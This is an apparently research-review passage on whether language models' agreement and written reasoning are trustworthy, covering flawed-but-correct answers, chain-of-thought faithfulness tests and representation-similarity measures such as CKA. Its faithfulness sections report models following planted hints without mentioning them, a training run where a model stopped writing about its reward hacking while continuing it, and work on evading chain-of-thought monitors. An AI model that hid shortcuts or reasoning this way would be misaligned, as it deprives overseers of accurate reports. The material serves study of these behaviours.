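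*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports far higher rates for three older open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Mistral 7B's reasoning was flawed for 50% of its right answers, Llama 3 8B's for 55% and Qwen 2.5 7B's for 69%. The highest rate was 84%, for Qwen on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Advani had three language models score each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and counted an argument as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

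An average can be too strict or too lenient because it ignores how much each step matters. One wrong step out of four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed even if the step is a side remark, while one out of ten gives 0.9, which passes even if the whole conclusion depends on that step. Some of the errors Advani has in mind are serious, though. In one illustration, an agent works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gets 12 instead of 16, so its two mistakes produce the correct answer.

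Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. When the models had to decide which of two responses was better, the explanation was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those by a small model trained as a judge. In one example, a model chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution because of its structure and wrote that both were factually correct. The human reviewer had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

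They attribute this to the number of possible answers. Suppose that 70% of a model's arguments are sound and lead to the right answer, while the other 30% lead to an answer at random. With two options, half of the unsound arguments reach the right answer, so 15 ÷ 85 = 18% of right answers come from unsound arguments. With four options the share is 10%, and with a thousand it is 0.04%.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Advani's arithmetic problems also require a number rather than a choice, yet 44% to 63% of the right answers to them counted as flawed. Small models make more slips, and scoring every step with a rubric counts slips that do not affect the conclusion. Training may matter too, since the model that produced Mang and colleagues' miracle steps was rewarded only for correct final answers.

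The rates for preference judgments also depend on the rubric. An explanation counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human reviewer's, so a valid reason that the reviewer did not mention could count against the model. On 49 hand-labelled examples, the best version of this comparison matched the labels 92% to 94% of the time.

An answer can also stay the same while the support for it changes. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the rationales passed between agents in a question-answering system, for example by removing or corrupting them. Final answers stayed the same in 67% to 91% of cases, depending on the question set. Judgments of whether the answers were adequately supported stayed the same in only 31% to 50%.

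### Whether different reasons predict error

Even if many right answers rest on bad arguments, differences between models' arguments are a warning sign only if they are more common when the models agree on a wrong answer than when they agree on a right one. The developers of the conditional stability score predict that it will detect shared answers that models have rationalised in different ways, which a count of answers would miss. They have planned a test with Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on two sets of mathematics problems, but their July 2026 paper has no results.

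The evidence most favourable to agreement reached for different reasons comes from content moderation. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five agents, all copies of one model, different priorities, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 online comments and explained why. Wawer and Chudziak call it divergent agreement when the agents reach the same decision but embeddings of their explanations are dissimilar, and they interpret it as a sign of robustness. Human annotators disagreed less about these comments than about those on which the agents agreed for similar reasons (an average of 0.351 versus 0.638, on a scale from 0 to 1).

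Wawer and Chudziak found the same pattern with 1,000 comments in *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), where the averages were 0.34 and 0.59. Divergent agreement still had the lowest human disagreement when they switched from GPT-5.4 Nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M3. However, the agents agreed for similar reasons on only 24 comments in the smaller study and 41 in the larger one.

These results do not show that divergent agreement is more often right, because there was no answer key and disagreement among annotators measures how contested a comment is. The prompts also built in differences between the explanations. An agent concerned with the law and one concerned with community norms can reach the obvious verdict on a plainly abusive comment for different reasons, while on a borderline comment both may discuss the same ambiguity. When all five agents had identical prompts, the four-way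 sorting by agreement and similarity predicted human disagreement no better than similarity alone. Across all 1,000 comments, including those on which the agents disagreed, human disagreement tended to be higher when the explanations were less similar, with a correlation of 0.38.

An experiment with an answer key points the other way. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, sampled 6 or 12 responses to each multiple-choice question from four older open models. They then changed the vote so that an answer gained weight if the responses behind it resembled each other:

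score = λ × consistency + (1 − λ) × share of responses,

where λ sets the balance between the two. With a model that measured how far each response implied the others, accuracy was 0.55 to 1.07 percentage points higher than with a plain majority vote. Measuring consistency in the models' activations instead raised it by 0.76 to 1.84 points.

In this experiment, similar reasons were a weak sign that an answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues tuned λ on half of the questions and tested it on the rest, counting only questions on which the samples had given more than one answer. Their method helps choose between rival answers, but that doesn't show whether to trust an answer that every sample shares. Multiple-choice questions may also favour the method, because unrelated mistakes are more likely to lead to the same answer.

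Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, come closer to testing unanimous answers. They had a model write five solutions to each question, then choose the better solution in several pairs. They estimated a ranking from these choices and repeated the process with different pairs. In their illustration, all five solutions give the same wrong answer, but one of them moves from first place to last between rankings. On reasoning tasks, answers were more likely to be wrong when the rankings were unstable, and more likely to be right when several solutions ranked about equally.

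The researchers combined these rankings with the spread of the final answers to predict whether at least one of the five solutions was wrong. Solutions with different answers can't all be right, so the spread alone should reveal an error whenever the answers differ. Adding the rankings can improve the prediction only by helping to catch cases where all five solutions give the same wrong answer.

For Qwen 3 32B on MATH-500, the spread of answers alone gave a 0.817 probability of rating an unreliable question below a reliable one. This implies that about 37% of the unreliable questions had unanimous wrong answers, since 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 is about 0.817. Adding the measure of how evenly matched the solutions were raised the probability to 0.882. If disputed questions still rank as least reliable, this added measure separated unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones with a probability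 of about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. The same calculation gives only 0.53 to 0.61 for the other four models.

However, evenly matched solutions may not contain different reasons, since five nearly identical solutions would also be hard to rank. The experiment therefore shows that a model's comparisons of its own solutions contain some information about unanimous errors, but it doesn't show whether different arguments for the same answer are a good or bad sign.

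Wang and Yang have most of the data needed to calculate the likelihood ratio for differing reasons. They scored the arguments behind hundreds of shared answers to questions with an answer key, and released the scores. But they report alignment and accuracy only as separate averages, and leave how the two are related to later work.

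## Whether written reasoning reports the computation behind the answer

Comparing written arguments shows how models reached a shared answer only if the arguments describe what the models actually did. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness is separate from soundness. If model B applies its rule about palindromes, its argument that 1,001 is not prime is faithful but unsound. Model A's argument is sound, but it is unfaithful if the model recalled the factorisation and then wrote out a division. Checking both arguments for mistakes would expose B's bad rule but would not show that A had recalled the answer.

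### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is sound but unfaithful. The explanation gives the school method, which adds the units first (6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1) and then the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. Anthropic found that the model reached 95 through two parallel paths, without any carrying.

Suppose the path that estimates the sum's rough size puts it between 88 and 97, a range invented for illustration. The path for the last digit gives 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and in this range it is 95. The rough estimate already includes the ten that a person would carry.

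The two methods would behave differently on other sums. The school method works for numbers of any length, as long as the person keeps track of the carrying. The parallel method needs an estimate that narrows the sum to about ten candidates, which is much harder with twelve-digit numbers. Someone who believed the model's description would expect it to add long numbers as well as short ones. The methods can also produce the same mistake, since a person who forgets to carry gets 85 and so does a model whose estimate is ten too low.

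The model probably describes the school method because its training data contains many explanations of it, and it could learn to write one without using the method. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes first and can affect the answer. If the model had written "carry 1" before answering, it could have read those words and used them. *How a LLM thinks*, an overview of the research, also notes that Anthropic traced the computation in a replacement model, a more interpretable version of Haiku. The finding therefore depends on how well the replacement matches the original.

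### Planting a hint

Tracing a computation takes hours even for a short prompt, so researchers usually test faithfulness by observing the model's behaviour. In one common test, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

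Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models mention hints that influenced their answers, in a study summarised in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The researchers then trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In an example about cancer risk, the hint pointed to fish, the wrong option. The model wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

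*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 openly released models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. One type only changed the order of the options. With the other five, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times.

Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. The other measure searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and counted any match as acknowledgment. If there was no match, a panel of three models judged the reasoning.

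| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
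| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The measures differ most on the professor's hint. A model can mention the professor and then argue separately for the same option. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet might not, because the argument doesn't rely on the professor. Both measures are reasonable, but they give very different results on the same texts.

The rate also depends on the model and the wording of the hint. With Sonnet as the judge, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that R1 scored higher because the new hints were more explicit and Sonnet applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may also have changed between the studies.

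*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a simpler keyword search, which Young calls approximate, to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers to the user. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. When Young sorted 10,506 cases this way, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

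Some of the gap may come from chance matches, because the reasoning was usually much longer than the answer and the keywords included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which often appear in ordinary arguments. But length is unlikely to explain most of the gap. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest reasoning in the study, yet 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers contained a keyword. Comparing only the explanations in its final answers would have missed every sign of the hint in its reasoning.

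*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. A model that admits to following a planted hint may still leave out influences that nobody tested for. A switch to the suggested answer is also imperfect evidence that the hint influenced the model, since it might have changed its answer for another reason.

### Asking the question both ways round

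Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested faithfulness without planting anything in the prompts. They used pairs of questions where one answer should be yes and the other no, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" After they filtered out ambiguous questions, 4,834 pairs remained. Fifteen models from six developers answered every question ten times.

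In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks plausible alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

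The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and that lean favoured the wrong answer on the version it got wrong more often. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

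The last figure looks far better than the 25% of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged, but the two figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had influenced, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many that a model can answer from correctly recalled facts, with no need to rationalise.

The contradictions could also arise because changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning could faithfully report a mistaken memory. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the models' activations before the reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

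Reversing a question can expose an error even without an answer key, because if a model's two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Two models that agree on one version may disagree on the other, or both may contradict themselves. A reader couldn't detect either from the arguments they wrote for just one version.

### Cutting or corrupting the text

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. The models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written reasoning.

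If the answer stays the same after such a change, that doesn't prove the written reasoning was unfaithful. The model may have noticed the inserted error and corrected it, or the text may have contained a second argument that was sufficient by itself. The model might also do the same calculation internally that it describes in writing. For example, it could divide 1,001 by 7 in its activations and also write out the division. Deleting the written division would not change the answer, even though the text accurately described the calculation.

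If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model used the text, but the text may still leave out other things that affected the answer. For example, a model might rely on every line of a calculation but have chosen its starting assumption because of a hint the text doesn't mention.

### Reading when the model settled on an answer

A third kind of test uses the model's activations to estimate when it reached its answer. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and normally converts only the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, to show which words already have high probability there.

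In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this after each reasoning step in nine open models (7 to 32 billion weights) on seven sets of questions. They counted a model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

The researchers sorted about 168,000 disagreements into overlapping categories. The largest category, with 58.0% of the disagreements, contained steps during which the probability of the answer barely changed. They interpret these as steps the model wrote after its answer was fixed. Replacing these steps with other text lowered final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing other steps did. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the reasoning off at one of these steps than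 when they cut it off at a random step. That comparison is weaker evidence, because if these steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves more of the reasoning.

The measure behind the 61.9% counts disagreement in both directions, so the other 38.1% of steps aren't necessarily all cases where the model committed early. The correct answer can also appear in the text before the model favours it, for instance when the model lists the options. The rate also varied widely between tasks. Activations and text agreed on 91.4% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

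The test follows only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one, which limits its use for studying shared mistakes. An early answer also may not be a settled conclusion. When Mo and colleagues interrupted models to ask for an answer, the early consensus was right far less often than the models' final answer.

Examining a model's activations may also add little to what a reader can learn from the transcript. In tests on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

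### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If written reasoning explained a decision, it should change when the decision does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by giving eight models factual questions and a document containing a wrong answer. With one prompt, the model saw the document after its own answer. With another, it was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

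In 71 cases, the same model followed the document with one prompt and rejected it with the other. The reasoning behind these opposite answers had an average embedding similarity of 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 measured when the model gave the same answer both times. Reasoning about two unrelated questions had a similarity of only 0.140.

In one case, the document claimed that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. With both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his astronomy, his discovery of a comet and his guitar teaching. It rejected the claim with one prompt, but with the other it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document.

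The 96% figure may understate how informative the reasoning is. Embeddings mostly capture topic, so two texts about the same astronomer will get a high similarity score whatever their conclusions. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. This kept differences between the prompts from affecting the score, but it also removed the words a model would use to report which source it had relied on. The result shows that most of the text lists facts about the subject, and that a similarity score can miss the few words that explain the decision.

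GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Its similarity was 0.132 lower for opposite answers than for matching ones, but this comes from only 12 pairs. Some models showed their internal reasoning separately from the explanation for the user. When their answers were opposite, the internal reasoning changed more than the explanation did (similarity of 0.709 versus 0.787). Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of that difference.

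Jeripity Venkata recommends giving more attention to a model's stated confidence than to its argument. On obscure questions, models that rated their confidence lower were more likely to follow the document. But stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the answer beforehand, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

### When a model needs the text

Most of these tests used questions that a model could answer without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges this about the hint experiments and suggests that a model may be unable to avoid revealing its reasoning on a harder task. Emmons and colleagues make this argument in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025).

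A language model's network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it must produce the next word. To do a longer calculation, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. For example, a model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers this way writes out partial products and then adds them. If someone changed a digit in one of the partial products, the answer should change too, because the text is part of the computation.

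Young describes a 2025 analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as arguing that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's own figures support this, since the reasoning often contained signs of a hint that the final answer didn't mention. A reader can look for such signs without having a complete account of the computation.

The evidence that harder tasks make reasoning more faithful is mixed. Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on difficult mathematics and coding problems. At first, the share of hints it acknowledged rose in relative terms by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. With further training, the share levelled off at 28% and 20%. Anthropic measured this on multiple-choice questions, which the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to answer. The experiment therefore shows how well the habit carries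 over to such questions, but not how faithful the reasoning is on tasks that require it.

Li and colleagues found that written reasoning improved accuracy most on tasks where the text and the activations agreed least about when the model had reached its answer, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to contradict the argument, but much of the correlation came from one set of planning problems, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used ranks instead of the raw figures. Their measure also concerns timing, and a model could need its written steps to reach an answer and still favour that answer several steps before stating it.

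Even where the argument holds, it applies only to steps that a model can't do internally. A model can follow a professor's hint without a long calculation, so it could write out every line of a difficult derivation faithfully and still not mention that it chose an assumption because the prompt suggested it. If two models derive the same long number through different written calculations, they probably computed it differently in some way. Different short explanations for the same multiple-choice option are much weaker evidence of a difference in computation.

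### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google reported an accidental example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer writing about its reward hacks, even if it kept using them.

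According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

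The model concealed less than the drop in wording suggests. It still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end of training, down from 88.8% at the start. But anyone who judged the training by the text alone would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. Google had not used the run for any production model.

A model's reasoning may omit a shortcut even if its developer never penalised the text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended on the answers, and the models still hardly ever mentioned the hints they had learned to exploit.

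### What this means for comparing arguments

Two models can write the same argument but compute the answer differently. If one model adds by carrying and another uses Haiku's parallel paths, both may explain that 6 + 9 is 15 and that they carried the 1. Their explanations would be nearly identical, but only one model might fail on longer numbers. Researchers need to compare the models' circuits to find such a difference.

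The same cause can also lead two models to the same answer even when their arguments differ. In Young's experiment, the five types of text hint made a model switch to the suggested wrong answer in about 34% of runs. If two such models responded independently to the same hint, both would switch to the same wrong option on about 12% of questions (0.34 × 0.34). In the earlier example, two independent models that were each right 80% of the time shared a wrong answer on only 1.3% of questions.

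A reader often couldn't tell that a hint was responsible. If 28.6% of final answers contain a word related to the hint, and the two models omit such words independently, then neither answer contains one in about half of these cases (0.714 × 0.714). The reader would see two models supporting the same option, perhaps for different reasons, and might take them for independent confirmations.

Differences between arguments could still help predict errors, even when neither argument reports how the model reached its answer. If models have learned standard justifications for right answers but must invent them for wrong ones, their arguments will differ more often when the answer is wrong. That difference would come from how models write justifications, and would not show that they had computed the answer in different ways.

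Changing the prompt is a more direct way to look for a shared cause. Someone who suspects that a passage in the prompt has misled both models can remove it and ask again. If both answers change, both models probably relied on the passage, whatever reasons they gave. If neither changes, the passage probably wasn't the cause.

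## Comparing internal representations across models and training runs

Removing a passage from a prompt tests one suspected cause at a time. Researchers with a model's weights can also record its activations on many inputs and compare them with another model's. They call the pattern of activations an input produces that input's representation.

The units of one network don't correspond to those of another. Unit 12 in one network might respond to French text, while in a copy trained from another seed, unit 305 or several units together might do so. The networks may also have different numbers of units. Most methods therefore compare relations between inputs. If one network represents two questions similarly, these methods check whether the other network does too.

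### Centred kernel alignment

The standard measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

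CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly every unit in one network varies with every unit in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If each network has a single unit, CKA is their squared correlation.

In an invented example, four networks with two units each process the same four inputs.

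| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | CKA with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Q | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| R | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.78 |
| S | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |

Q is P with its units swapped, so CKA stays at 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging all of it equally also leaves CKA at 1. R triples the activations of P's first unit, which lowers CKA to 0.78, since the numerator is 6² + 2² = 40 and the denominator is √8 × √328 = 51.2. An older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is unaffected by such stretching and would give R a 1. Kornblith and colleagues think CCA is unaffected by too many kinds of change. They proved that any measure unchanged by all reversible linear changes gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent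 directions as there are inputs.

S places input 1 opposite input 3, whereas P places it opposite input 2. Their score of 0.5 is below chance, though it may sound like partial similarity. Shuffling the order of S's inputs before comparing gives a score of 1 for a third of the possible orders and 0.5 for the rest, an average of 0.67. With few inputs, even unrelated networks can get a high CKA.

### Neighbours and stitching

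For each input, nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k closest other inputs in each network and calculates the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. For n inputs, unrelated networks have an average overlap of k/(n − 1). The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the more distant inputs are arranged.

In model stitching, researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple learned transformation and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the second network's later layers can use the first network's representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined networks trained on different sets of images with little harm to performance. Early layers were more interchangeable than later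 ones. Stitching doesn't detect differences that the learned transformation can correct. It also doesn't show that the first network's own later layers use the same information.

### Networks that differ only in seed

In early comparisons, researchers tried to match individual units. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues measured correlations between the units of different networks and looked for the pairing with the highest total. Work in 2017 and 2018 suggested that the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds had little in common.

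Kornblith and colleagues showed that how similar two networks' representations appear depends on the measure used. They trained ten identical image classifiers from different seeds and, for each layer in one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with centered kernel alignment (CKA), 45.4% with linear regression, and only 1.4% with one version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

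The test shows that corresponding layers are more alike than other layers, but they could still differ a lot. The networks mainly shared their strongest directions of variation. Near the output, they shared about ten of these directions, the number of image classes they had learned to tell apart.

### Whether capable models converge

Huh and colleagues argue that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggest that this happens because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

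"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it measured how many of the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model matched the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text.

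The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1. Later work adopted this study's settings of ten neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs. With those settings, a score of 0.16 would mean that two models share 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of it may come from the captions, which omit much of what an image shows, and more detailed captions did raise the overlap.

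Researchers still disagree widely about the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to search.

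Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs many times, repeating the whole search each time, and counting only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

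Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, corrected CKA still tended to rise with size. They therefore consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges.

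A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to larger sets testing much finer distinctions. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand inputs but the closest 0.01% of a hundred thousand. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that models agree across the whole representation, based on the shortest tree of links that connects all the inputs. When Shi and colleagues re-examined this result, they found that about 88% of the links two models shared merely joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

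*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations count. Under a strict definition, models of different widths could hardly ever converge, and under a very permissive one they would converge almost automatically when there are few inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that similar structure may reflect spurious correlations, and that researchers need to study how a system uses its representations.

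Even if the hypothesis is right about similarity, agreement would not be safe to rely on, because the leaderboard studies found that more accurate models also share more of their wrong answers.

### The same function from different representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that networks can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently. The proof concerns networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. For an input x, the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden representation to QW₁x but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

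Network R's first unit is three times as active as network P's. If R's next layer gives that unit a third of the weight that P's does, the two networks produce identical outputs even though their CKA is 0.78. Networks with a CKA of 1 can also produce different outputs. For example, two networks could both have P's hidden representation, but one could output the first unit and the other the second.

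Braun and colleagues worked out every optimal solution for such networks and found that the hidden representations can take almost any arrangement. In one solution, the points that represent the inputs form the outline of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

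The paper considers why ordinary training doesn't produce representations like the elephant. In the linear case, resistance to noise in the weights forces a network to use a representation that reflects the task, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. The solutions that noise in the weights disturbs least all have the same similarities between inputs, which the training data fully determine. Trained networks may therefore resemble each other partly because training favours robust solutions with small weights. The proof shows that similar representations do not guarantee the same behaviour, but experiments are needed to measure how often trained language models match in one and not the other.

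### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such a separation in 16 openly released models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The models included Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, all several generations old. Usama and Chang gave them 800 problems, 200 each on primary-school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to write. The main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

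| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that 0 to 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that 10 to 14 of them solved | 0.830 |
| Both models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| The models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Both models were right | 0.897 |
| Both models were wrong | 0.959 |
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision stage | 0.274 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584), and so did CKA when the analysis included the two largest models (0.901 and 0.839). In 83 of the 91 pairs, the models' representations were also more alike on questions they answered differently than on questions they answered the same way. Similar representations of a question therefore did not indicate that two models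 would agree on its answer.

Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make a model spread its attention more evenly across the words in the prompt, which reduces differences between models. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved (correlations of about −0.41 to −0.48). They did not test whether this spread causes the similarity between models.

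The pattern reverses in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models would compute alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test. On everyday situations, the difference was in the expected direction but only 0.007, so the effect is clear in just two of the four subjects.

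Chance similarity may also inflate these scores, because they are raw CKA. The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224, both fewer than the thousands of units in each layer of models this size. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because they are similar in size. It could explain some of the gap between same and different answers, since the number of questions in each group varied from pair to pair and smaller groups get higher scores by chance. CKA was also 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, but the four-input example shows that a high score on so few inputs means little.

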